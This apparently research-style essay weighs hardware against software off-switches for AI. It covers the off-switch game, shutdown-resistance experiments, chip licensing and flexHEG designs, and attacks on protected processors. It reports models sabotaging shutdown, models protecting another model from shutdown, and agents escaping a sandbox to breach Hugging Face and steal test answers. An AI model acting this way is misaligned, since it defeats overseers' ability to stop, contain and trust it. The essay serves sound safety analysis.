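Other advocates worry more about what people might do with the chips than about deceptive models. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) argues that a switch inside the chip would guard against theft and diversion to places with little oversight. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a chip that would need valid authorisation to run, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

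### A physical button that is a software control

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a test in which a language model had to patrol a room using a robot dog. The model received images from the dog's camera and sent it movement commands. The researchers put a big red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN" in the room. Pressing it was supposed to shut down the robot at its next action.

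After seeing a person press the button, the model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this less common, but it still happened in some simulated trials. Ten trials are too few to tell whether the real robot behaved differently from the simulated one.

The physical button was a software control because its signal passed through code that the model could edit. A button that broke the circuit between the battery and the rest of the robot would have been a hardware control.

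The test therefore supports the claim that AI can defeat software controls. It provides no evidence about hardware ones.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examines how hard it would be to carry out Turing's idea of turning off the power at strategic moments. Some had argued that a machine would have no reason to resist being switched off unless programmed to protect itself. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the paper, had already answered that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine with no interest in survival may still need to keep running to finish its task.

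In the game, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what the person wants. It can act at once, bypassing the off-switch; propose the action and wait, giving the person a chance to switch it off; or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the robot calculates a 60% chance that its action is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. If the person knows which it is and always chooses correctly, the expected values are:

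acting at once = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

waiting = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never gains by disabling its off-switch if the person overseeing it always chooses correctly. If the robot is uncertain whether an action is good or bad, it does strictly better by leaving the switch alone and waiting for the person's decision, because the person stops the action only when it would do harm.

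Real people make mistakes, however. If the robot is certain that its action is worth +10 and the person wrongly switches it off one time in ten, waiting for the person's decision is worth 9 on average, while acting immediately is worth 10. The robot then does better by bypassing the switch.

For an action worth either +10 or −10, we can work out exactly when the robot should wait. Let p be the probability it gives to the action being good, and e the chance that the person makes the wrong choice, whether the action is good or bad:

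acting at once = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

waiting = 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

Waiting is worth more than acting only if the robot is more likely to be wrong than the person is. This means 1 − p must be greater than e, where p is the probability that the robot is right and e is the person's error rate. If p is 60%, the robot should wait as long as the person errs less than 40% of the time. If p is 95%, it should bypass anyone who errs more than 5% of the time.

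Sometimes a machine should not let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off-switch. The danger is a machine that is confident and wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the person is fallible, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it has some uncertainty about what the person wants.

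Designers can't solve the problem by making machines as uncertain as possible, because a machine with no idea what people want is useless. The argument for deference also has a gap, because in the game the person's decision is the robot's only source of further information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the absence of another source as a separate condition for the result to hold.

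### The same incentive with a physical switch

These calculations are the same whether the switch is hardware or software. A robot that gets 10 by acting and 9 by waiting would still do better without supervision if the switch were a circuit breaker. In the game, the robot can prevent a shutdown "by whatever means", which could include misleading the person or moving to another computer.

A physical switch can make a robot's attempt to avoid being switched off less likely to succeed. Suppose success is worth 10 to the robot, waiting is worth 9, and a failed attempt ends with the robot switched off, which is worth 0. An attempt that succeeds with probability q is then worth 10q, so it is better than waiting only if q is more than 0.9. A reliable enough switch could therefore deter the robot from trying, even though success would still be worth more to it than waiting.

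Researchers call a machine that accepts correction *corrigible*. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, cites the 2015 definition by Nate Soares and colleagues. A corrigible machine tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes. A hardware switch may help people turn the machine off, but it does not prevent the machine from deceiving whoever decides when to use it.

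Soares and colleagues tried adding terms to a machine's goals to make it accept shutdown. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this at best left the machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed building agents with no preference between running for a shorter time and a longer one. Such agents would not need to be uncertain about their goals.

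Thorstad doubts that such arguments show that dangerous AI would be hard to shut down. Staying on may help a machine achieve one goal but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. Thorstad compares this to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. Today's language models resemble the dog more than the robot in the game, because developers train them to follow instructions as well as to finish tasks. Only experiments can show which a model will do when the two conflict.

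### Palisade's shutdown experiments

Palisade Research published the best-known experiments in July 2025. Its researchers gave each model simple maths problems to solve on a computer where it could run commands. Partway through, the model received a message that the computer would shut down, which would prevent it from finishing. The researchers recorded whether the model allowed the shutdown or sabotaged it.

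OpenAI's o3 sabotaged shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that in the same experiment OpenAI's codex-mini did so 30 times, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro nine times and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet three times. None of these runs included an instruction about what to do in a shutdown.

The researchers then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied every time, but three OpenAI models still sabotaged some shutdowns. Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never resisted, with or without the instruction.

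Some readers objected that the models had conflicting orders, since they could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. Palisade Research responded with clearer instructions, and resistance fell. But codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs when instructed to allow it "even if you have not completed the task". That rate was higher than its original one partly because Palisade had also changed the set-up in ways that increased resistance.

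The largest increase came from moving the instruction from the user's message to the developer's. OpenAI trains its models to give the developer's instructions priority, so this should have made them more obedient. Palisade Research could not explain the result.

Another variation suggested a possible survival motive. When the researchers warned models that this was their only copy and that they would never run again, every model they tested resisted more often. Palisade Research cautioned that the models had probably recognised the situation as fictional.

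A later study by the group covered 13 models and, according to *Existential Indifference* (2026), more than 100,000 trials. Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time when they were not instructed to allow it. With that instruction, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the researchers added that the shutdown mattered more than the task, and fell to 2% only when they said that the instruction took priority over "literally any other". *Existential Indifference* gives a maximum resistance rate of 97% despite explicit instructions not to interfere, which may reflect where the researchers placed the instruction.

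### Whether the instructions were to blame

Researchers at Google DeepMind thought the main cause was confusion about priorities. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version. They counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including looking around the computer before complying. By this measure, the model complied in 7% of runs when given no instruction about shutdown and 84% when told to allow it.

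The model's written reasoning showed it trying to finish the maths or save its progress. It often suggested that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. The researchers rewrote the instructions to say that shutdown took precedence and to explain which command to run. Compliance rose to 100% and stayed there when the researchers told the model that a newer one would replace it. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs. All three models complied when the shutdown request came after they had finished the task.

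An independent rerun supports both groups' measurements. A participant in a one-week project programme at BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, ran Palisade Research's test 100 times on o4-mini and found resistance in about 15% of runs, compared with the 23.4% Palisade had reported for the same model and instruction. The rate fell to zero with wording modelled on Google DeepMind's.

These results are good evidence that the models have no strong drive to survive at any cost, but they give less assurance that an off-switch would work. Palisade Research replied that models will often face conflicting instructions in the real world, according to Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*. A user who asks an agent to finish a report by Friday is unlikely to add that an emergency stop should take priority over the deadline. Google DeepMind's researchers accept that unclear instructions could lead to harmful accidents.

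A system that complies in every test run may still sometimes fail to shut down. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of about 0.3%, or 300 failures in every 100,000 shutdown attempts.

One commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that the models had worked out that avoiding shutdown would help them, and that clear instructions had merely outweighed this reasoning. If so, developers would need a new instruction for every other harmful shortcut a model might discover. Another commenter replied that the results could be explained just as well by the models simply trying to finish the assigned task. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because clearer instructions would be expected to work under both.

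A software off-switch has failed if the model disables it, even if the model does so only to finish some arithmetic. The motive matters more when choosing a remedy, since clearer instructions would do little against a model with a hidden aim of its own.

All of these experiments also put the shutdown program where the model could change it. A sensible operator would run it on a different computer, with permissions the model lacked. The experiments are a good reason to keep an off-switch where a model can't change it, but they don't show that a model could defeat one kept there.

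Thorstad adds that the maths task involved no serious harm and that persistent resistance was largely confined to Grok 4. Later work suggests the problem extends beyond that task. In *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, Rogelberg (2026) reports for Fortune on a 2026 study by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which seven models acted to keep another model from being shut down.

### Newer models and verified requests

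A model that receives a stop request also has to determine whether the request is genuine. If it obeys every request, an outsider can stop it by hiding one in a file it reads, but if it treats them all as suspect, it may ignore its operator.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took records of agents doing programming and other computer tasks, inserted a shutdown request partway through, and asked a model to continue from there. The model could use a separate program to check whether the request carried the operator's digital signature. They tested seven models on 150 tasks or recorded sessions, with six kinds of request at ten points in each, for a total of 63,000 trials.

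Models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' work. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller test without the signature check, and another in which they hid unauthorised requests in the task data. The results for Terminal-Bench 2 were:

| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no signature check | Stopped for a hidden, unauthorised request |
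|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Anthropic's Fable 5 complied with every genuine stop request on these tasks when it could check signatures. Without that check, it ignored almost a quarter of them, but it also stopped for only one of the 32 hidden requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed much more often without the check, which also made it easy for an outsider to stop.

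In the recordings of real developers' work, 61% of the failures came even after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models replied that the task came first or was nearly finished. When told in one request that the computing budget was running out and that it must stop immediately, Kimi K3 tried to finish faster.

The experiment measures only whether a model agrees to stop. An operator can usually end the model's program without asking it, so a refusal would not necessarily keep the model running. But a model that persuaded its operator never to send a request would get a perfect score. The models may also have recognised the test, since the AI judges that Biyani and colleagues used found the benchmark transcripts very easy to identify.

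### The Hugging Face incident

The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is better evidence that AI can defeat software controls. The barriers around the agents' test environment were supposed to be out of their reach, unlike the shutdown program in Palisade Research's experiments.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI had identified its own models as the source. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no evidence of tampering with the models it hosts for the public.

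OpenAI (2026) gave its account five days later. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that the company never intended to release. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure that ability in full. The test environment had no direct internet access, only a controlled route for installing software. The agents got past the controls, searched for the test's answers, and obtained them from Hugging Face's production database. OpenAI found no sign that they had any broader aim.

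According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and began to contain it on 20 July. By then Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity on its own systems.

A monitoring tool had raised an earlier alert on 27 June about agents taking the same test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline and blocked some of the routes the agents had used. It resumed the cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure.

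This is strong evidence for the first premise. OpenAI, a leading AI company, had built the barriers specifically to contain models during hacking tests, and the models got through. But these models were unusually good at hacking, and OpenAI had removed safeguards that its customers' agents have. According to the technical report, OpenAI's production guardrails would have detected the incident, though that is a judgement in hindsight, and monitoring software does miss some misconduct.

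The incident is weaker evidence for a hardware off-switch. Nobody tried to shut the agents down during the breach, so the incident does not show whether they would have resisted. The staff could already have stopped the run on 27 June but chose not to, so a switch wired into every chip would have made no difference unless someone had decided to use it. The fourth premise, that people will recognise the danger and act, failed that day.

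Hardware could have helped more with containment, since agents on machines with no physical network connection could not have reached Hugging Face on their own.

### The case for software controls

Software can stop a small part of a system and leave the rest running. Axios reports that Salesforce's MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and blocks the credentials the agent needs. Cutting the power to a server, by contrast, stops all the work running on it, including work for customers whose agents caused no problem.

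Developers can also improve software controls quickly. Google DeepMind's researchers rewrote a few sentences and eliminated the resistance they had measured. Biyani and colleagues reduced Fable 5's failures on command-line tasks from 23% to none by adding a signature check. OpenAI has introduced a faster shutdown procedure since the Hugging Face incident. A company that found a mistake in an off-switch's circuitry, however, might have to replace the chips.

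Software controls are already in use and did not require a new generation of chips. Hugging Face detected and analysed the July intrusion largely with its own AI, while OpenAI was still unaware of it.

The case for software controls is weakest with models that are very good at finding flaws in software, because they may be able to use a flaw in a control to get past it. Developers can make this harder by putting several controls on separate machines, so that a model has to defeat each one. But OpenAI had more than one layer of protection in July, and quick repairs did not contain the agents for long. A hardware switch would be most useful as a backup when an operator can no longer trust the computers that run the software controls.

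For everyday faults, how precise a control is may matter more than how powerful it is. Someone who can pause a single suspicious agent can act at once, because a false alarm does little harm. If the only option is to cut the power to a data centre, they have a strong reason to wait for more evidence.

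## How an off-switch is built into a chip

An off-switch inside each AI chip could stop individual chips without cutting the power to a whole data centre. In most designs, the chip runs only while it has permission, and the permission expires. Whoever issues the permission can stop the chip by not renewing it, without having to send an order to stop.

Researchers call this permission an *operating licence*. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed it for AI chips in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security. A security module on each data-centre chip would check for a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, and would block the chip if the key had expired. The scheme was mainly meant to enforce export controls, since a smuggled chip would stop working when its last licence ran out. RAND suggested a similar scheme the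 same month. In its version, according to Ansari, an unlicensed chip would keep running at 1% of its normal performance.

Similar technology is already on sale. Intel On Demand unlocks features of a processor for customers who pay for them, and iPhones use security hardware to block unauthorised apps. But CNAS warns that manufacturers don't usually design these products to withstand a well-funded attacker who has physical access to the chip.

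### Licences checked by firmware

The off-switch closest to use is a firmware update that would add licensing to existing chips, described in Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024). Each licence is a small file that specifies one chip, a number of clock cycles and a licence number. The regulator signs the file with a private key. The chip's firmware holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100.

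The chip would then work as follows:

1. When it starts up, it looks in its permanent memory for a licence. The licence must be for that chip, carry a genuine signature, and have a higher number than any licence the chip has already used.
2. If there is no valid licence, the chip reports an error and does no calculations.
3. If there is one, the chip records the licence number, so that nobody can use the licence again, and adds the cycles to its allowance.
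4. The allowance falls with every cycle. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

The owner might try to replace the firmware, but two common security features make this difficult. *Secure boot* prevents the chip from starting with firmware that lacks the manufacturer's signature. *Rollback protection* prevents the owner from reinstalling an older, signed version that has no licence check. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 lists both. Anyone with the manufacturer's signing key could still remove the licence check by signing new firmware without it.

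A more practical problem is recording which licences the chip has used. The record has to survive a power cut, and the owner must not be able to erase it. Petrie suggests using spare electronic fuses, which the chip can blow but not restore. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of these. If it has 100 and works for five years, each licence has to last at least 18 days. In practice, licences would have to last longer, because turning the chip off wastes the rest of the current one. Long licences make the off-switch slow, since a chip can keep running until its licence ends. Alternatively, the chip could request a new licence every time it starts, which needs no permanent record but requires more communication with the regulator.

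Owners could also save up licences and keep running their chips after the regulator had stopped issuing them. Petrie would let regulators require proof that a chip had used its old licences before issuing more.

He estimated that a trial version would take about three months to develop and a sturdier one six, and that deployment would be possible within a year. When Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards in 2021, the task was harder because the card had to detect what kind of work it was doing, while a licence check only has to count.

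### Thousands of switches on one chip

With a firmware licence, an attacker who gets past a single check can use the whole chip. Petrie's later design, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, spreads the check over thousands of small circuits, called *security blocks*. Each block controls a simple operation that the chip can't do without. One block might add numbers, while another might send packets of data left if the first digit of the address is 0 and right if it is 1. If any of these operations fails, the chip's results are wrong. An attacker would therefore have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits packed in beside them.

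Each block on the chip has its own allowance of operations, which is zero when the chip powers on. To raise it, the block generates a *nonce*, a random number used only once, which the chip's owner sends to the authority that issues licences. The authority signs the nonce and returns it as a licence. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, then subtracts one for each operation it performs and stops when the allowance reaches zero.

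The nonce prevents anyone from reusing an old licence, because the next licence has to match a new number. Each nonce has 128 bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each received two licences per block per day for five years, the authority would issue about 3.7 × 10¹³ licences. The chance that a new nonce matched any of them would be about one in 10²⁵.

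An off-switch can be built as a dead man's switch, which stops the chip unless it keeps receiving new licences to run. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, compares AI off-switches with the safety systems that halt a refinery when they detect a hazard. A refinery's operator wants the stop signal to get through, but someone with stolen chips can unplug them from the internet and shield them from radio signals. That would block an order to stop, but the chips would still shut down because they could not receive new licences.

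The blocks would take up little space. The signature check needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* allows 40,000 for the whole block. For 10,000 blocks, the total is:

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 0.5% of them. Ansari doubts that 40,000 per block is enough once designers add protection against attackers who measure the circuit's power use or disturb its voltage. But even if each block were four times as large, the blocks would use only 2% of the transistors.

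Fitting the blocks into the design would be harder than finding room for them. Engineers would have to place them where they didn't delay the chip's calculations, and a fault in the blocks could disable chips that had valid licences. The authority would also have to produce 20 billion signatures a day, or about 230,000 a second, to issue two licences a day for every block on a million chips. Servers could do this, but the signing key would be in constant use, which would make it harder to protect.

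The supply of licences could also fail by accident. A chip that lost power during a network outage would restart with no allowance and no way to get one. The proposed remedy is licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. However, a runaway system could then keep working for days after the authority has decided to stop it.

To guard against a flaw in any one method, a chip could include several kinds of block. One kind, which uses no cryptography, stores 10,000 secret binary digits, and the authority keeps a copy. For each licence, the block requests the digits at 50 random positions. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper would have seen at most 5,000 digits, and so would typically know about 25 of the next 50 requested. The other 25 have 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible combinations. Trying them all at one guess a second would take just over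 a year.

### Slowing a chip down

An authority that was unsure whether a model was dangerous might prefer to slow it down rather than switch it off. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) designed circuits that slow a chip by restricting its access to its own memory, and tested them in a detailed simulation of Nvidia's A100 chip.

The most effective way to slow the chip depends on what the model is doing. When a model reads a prompt, the chip repeatedly reuses data stored in a fast on-chip memory called the L2 cache. Cutting this cache to an eighth of its size reduced performance by 80%. When a model writes its answer one token at a time, the chip spends much of its time waiting for data, so making the cache respond eight times more slowly had a similar effect. Each method had almost no effect on the other kind of work. The chip settled at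 its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond.

Software cannot reach the circuits, which need fewer than about 10,000 extra one-bit storage elements. But a model slowed by 80% can still do an hour's work in five hours. Ma and Forzani leave open how to detect misbehaviour and who gives the order to slow down. Their design would check a signature on the order to guard against forgeries, but a chip's owner could still block a genuine order. Expiring licences would solve this if a chip slowed down automatically when its licence ran out.

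### A second processor that checks the rules

Security blocks control whether a chip may run, but they don't examine what the chip is doing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device that would do both, called a flexHEG after the paper's title. It would enclose one or more AI chips in a tamper-proof case with a second, simpler computer called the *guarantee processor*. Co-author David Dalrymple had the original idea, and the British research agency ARIA commissioned the study.

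The case has to detect anyone trying to open it. One option is to run a fine conductor back and forth through the walls and monitor its electrical properties, which change if someone cuts or drills into it. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off. If they detect a break-in, the device erases its secret keys. It can also destroy the chip, for instance by discharging capacitors into it. The designers would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

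Cooling makes the case harder to build, because an AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests passing air through metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path for a probe, or sealing a loop of liquid inside and transferring its heat through the wall. A case around a whole rack would be simpler to build, but technicians could not safely open it to replace a broken chip, so the rack would need spares inside from the start.

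In their preferred design, the guarantee processor controls the only path into and out of the chip. It encrypts all outgoing data so that only approved devices can read it. They estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte. An H100's NVLink connection carries 900 gigabytes per second, so encrypting it would take 6.8 × 10¹³ operations per second, or about 3% of the chip's capacity for 8-bit operations. They guess that developers would tolerate a 1–2% increase in costs in ordinary circumstances and 5% if regulations required it.

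Rival governments would also have to trust the device. Petrie and Aarne would publish the design so that anyone could check it for hidden controls. They also suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and acting on the answer that at least two give.

### One device for several limits

A flexHEG could enforce a limit on intelligence as well as an off-switch. To enforce a cap on training compute, each guarantee processor would attach a signed receipt to every result that left its chip, showing how many operations had been used to produce that result. When chips combined their results, the processors would add up the receipts and count any shared work only once.

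Suppose two groups of chips start from the same half-trained model, which has already taken 5 × 10²⁴ operations, and each group adds 10²⁴. The combined model has taken 7 × 10²⁴ operations, within a cap of 10²⁵. Adding the groups' totals of 6 × 10²⁴ each would count the earlier training twice and wrongly put the model over the cap. The processors would block any further step that took the true total above 10²⁵.

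Developers could get around a limit on bandwidth by using groups that are far apart and rarely exchange data, but receipts would still work in that case. Distillation is harder to deal with because a stronger model's answers look like any other training text. Petrie and colleagues have not settled how to stop developers from bringing in extra compute disguised as training data. A developer could also train several models, each below the cap, and connect them afterwards.

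The same device could limit a model's abilities more directly by testing it at intervals during training and stopping the run if it scored too high. This would fail if the developer had trained the model to do badly on the test, which Petrie and colleagues consider a very difficult problem.

To enforce a rule about location, a trusted server would send the device a message, and the device would sign it and send it back. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a device that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Licensing would work much as it does with security blocks, but it could be limited to large training runs. The device could also require signatures from several governments. If a licence expired, the chip could still allow a short list of uses, such as running approved models or working in a small cluster.

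No such rule can detect how someone intends to use the results. A model that searches a program for security flaws does the same calculations whether its user wants to fix the flaws or exploit them. Petrie and colleagues also concluded that early versions could not rely on automatic checks alone and would probably need occasional physical inspections, so someone would have to keep a register of the chips and their owners.

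### What exists so far

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI hardware on a four-point scale. Ansari put off-switches in chips, remote disabling, counting operations on the chip and flexHEGs in the third category, "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Nobody had manufactured a security block or a flexHEG, or tested one against physical attacks. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale use by 2027.

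Engineers have built some of the parts of an off-switch. In November 2023, the Future of Life Institute and the startup Mithril Security demonstrated how the security module of an Intel processor could be used to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model, according to Wired (2024). An early flexHEG prototype measures a chip's power use, which can give clues about the work the chip is doing and is hard to falsify without altering the hardware.

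The most advanced part on the market is Nvidia's *confidential computing*, which keeps a customer's data secret from the machine's owner and can issue signed reports on the software the machine has loaded. It first appeared in the H100 generation, where it protected work on only one chip at a time. Nvidia's newer Blackwell systems could protect work on up to eight linked chips by October 2026, according to Super Protocol's documentation (2026). Confidential computing helps with verification, but it isn't an off-switch, because the owner can run other software without it. Outsiders would also find it hard to audit, because some of its components are proprietary and some of its functions are undocumented (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2026).

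Even publishing a chip's design would not prove that the factory had followed it. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) found that no single technique protects well enough against tampering during design and manufacture, and recommends using several together.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding flexHEG hardware to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would stop being useful for training the most advanced models 2.7 to 3.9 years after that. If manufacturers started now, the new chips would take over in 3.7 to 7.9 years, between the middle of 2030 and late 2034. Ansari expects the most demanding mechanisms to take six to eight years or more. A small group of governments could impose a design because a few companies control advanced chipmaking, but Ansari thinks that control could weaken by about 2032 or last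 until about 2036. On the slower estimates, the hardware could arrive too late for those governments to require it everywhere.

In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple want a publicly funded, open research programme to speed this up. CNAS suggests introducing the hardware in stages, starting with firmware licences, then chips that reveal tampering, and finally chips that resist it.

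### Chips already sold

No one can add security blocks to a finished chip. A firmware licence is the most realistic option for chips already in use, but the owner has to install it. Petrie suggests that governments could require the update by law or make it a condition of buying more chips, and manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. The chip could then send a signed report to prove that it had the new firmware and could not go back to the old version. This should work with large cloud companies, which want to keep buying chips, but smugglers have much less reason to cooperate.

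Some flexHEG parts could also go into existing servers. Petrie and Aarne favour replacing the network card, which connects a server to the rest of its cluster, with one containing a guarantee processor. The card could check the data passing between servers and cut off a server that broke the rules. But chips in the same server communicate over their own links, so cutting off the network would not stop a model that fits on one server.

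*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that a large share of the world's computing power will remain outside any such system during a long transition. That share could fall quickly. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia chips in use doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had an off-switch, older chips would provide about 8% of the total after three years.

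However, most of the older chips would still work. They would be too few and too slow to compete in training the most advanced models, but anyone who had copied the weights of a model like Amazon's Ergo could keep running it without a licence on four servers with eight H100s each.

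## Whether hardware controls are harder to defeat

The second premise in the argument for hardware controls is that an AI system cannot alter, deceive or ignore them. Whether that is true of a particular control depends on what whoever is trying to defeat it can do. An AI system can run programs, send messages and perhaps pay someone, but it cannot physically handle a chip itself. An owner with a laboratory can open a chip, measure it and hire engineers to modify it.

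Designers of off-switches for chips have mostly planned for attacks by the chips' owners. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes putting thousands of security blocks on each chip to check its licence. The main opponent it considers is a secret project with about $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise. A government that holds the chips and may have helped to make them is a harder opponent. Ansari sorts opponents into companies avoiding costs or reporting, well-funded groups in permissive countries, and governments. Neither source includes an AI system among the opponents it lists.

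A hardware control may work against a model but not against its owner, or the reverse. A model can't reach a circuit breaker that a technician throws by hand, but an owner who wants the model to run can leave the power on. Anyone proposing a hardware control should therefore say whether it is meant to stop the model, its owner, or both.

### The mining limiter

Nvidia has already tried to restrict what customers do with its chips. In 2021 it began selling graphics cards that slowed down when they detected cryptocurrency mining, because miners were buying cards it wanted gamers to have. According to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*, Nvidia accidentally unlocked the first version by releasing drivers without the limit. In August 2021, NiceHash, a mining software company, found a way to restore 70% of mining performance.

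The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) reports that NiceHash announced a full unlock on 7 May 2022, about a year after Nvidia had extended its crypto-mining limit to more of its cards. The unlock worked on every affected model except two.

PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* calls the limiter "hardware-based", but customers defeated it by installing a program. They needed no laboratory, and an AI system with control of the computer could have done the same. Limiting mining is harder than checking a licence, so the limiter's failure is weak evidence of how long a well-designed licence would last. But it is a good reason to check whether software can change a control described as "hardware".

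### Attacks on protected processors

Intel and AMD sell processors with protected areas that, like Nvidia's confidential computing, are supposed to keep data secret from whoever runs the machine. Researchers have broken several of these protections since 2025:

- KU Leuven announced in 2025 that its researchers and colleagues at the University of Birmingham had broken Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV with a module costing less than €50.
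- WireTap, which its authors disclosed in September 2025, broke Intel's SGX with equipment costing under $1,000, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post.
- Researchers at Purdue and Georgia Tech broke newer Intel and AMD protections that October, as SecurityWeek reports, and The Hacker News (2025) puts the cost at under $1,000 and adds that the attack also compromised Nvidia's protection.
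- De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, disclosed in September 2026 that they had undermined Intel's and AMD's protections with $159 of parts.

All four attacks require physical access to the server. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company does not plan to fix the weakness that the Purdue and Georgia Tech team found, because its protection is not meant to resist physical attacks. Intel and AMD gave a similar answer a year later, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. This is a fair defence of the products, but it does little to help a regulator who wants to stop smuggled chips from working, because smugglers have unlimited physical access to the chips.

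The attacks are less damaging to some off-switch designs than to others. The researchers read secrets or forged evidence about what a machine was running, but none of them unlocked a chip that had refused to work. In the main design for security blocks, the chip holds only a public key, so it has no secret to steal. A flexHEG's sealed case would also enclose the chip's memory, which would make it much harder to attach devices like those used in the attacks. A licence check in firmware is more exposed, because an owner who could forge the chip's signed report could pretend to have installed the check while still using the old firmware.

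These four results are not evidence that an AI system could defeat a hardware control by itself, but a fifth is more worrying. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that broke AMD's protection using software alone, according to Tom's Hardware. The attacker has to control the software that manages the server, as a dishonest cloud company would. An AI system that had taken over that software would be in the same position.

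### Why experts doubt security on the chip

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts for their study of how countries could verify an agreement on AI. One hardware specialist said that security researchers had broken every dedicated security module they had got hold of. The study also cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in protected processors and related technology from Intel and AMD.

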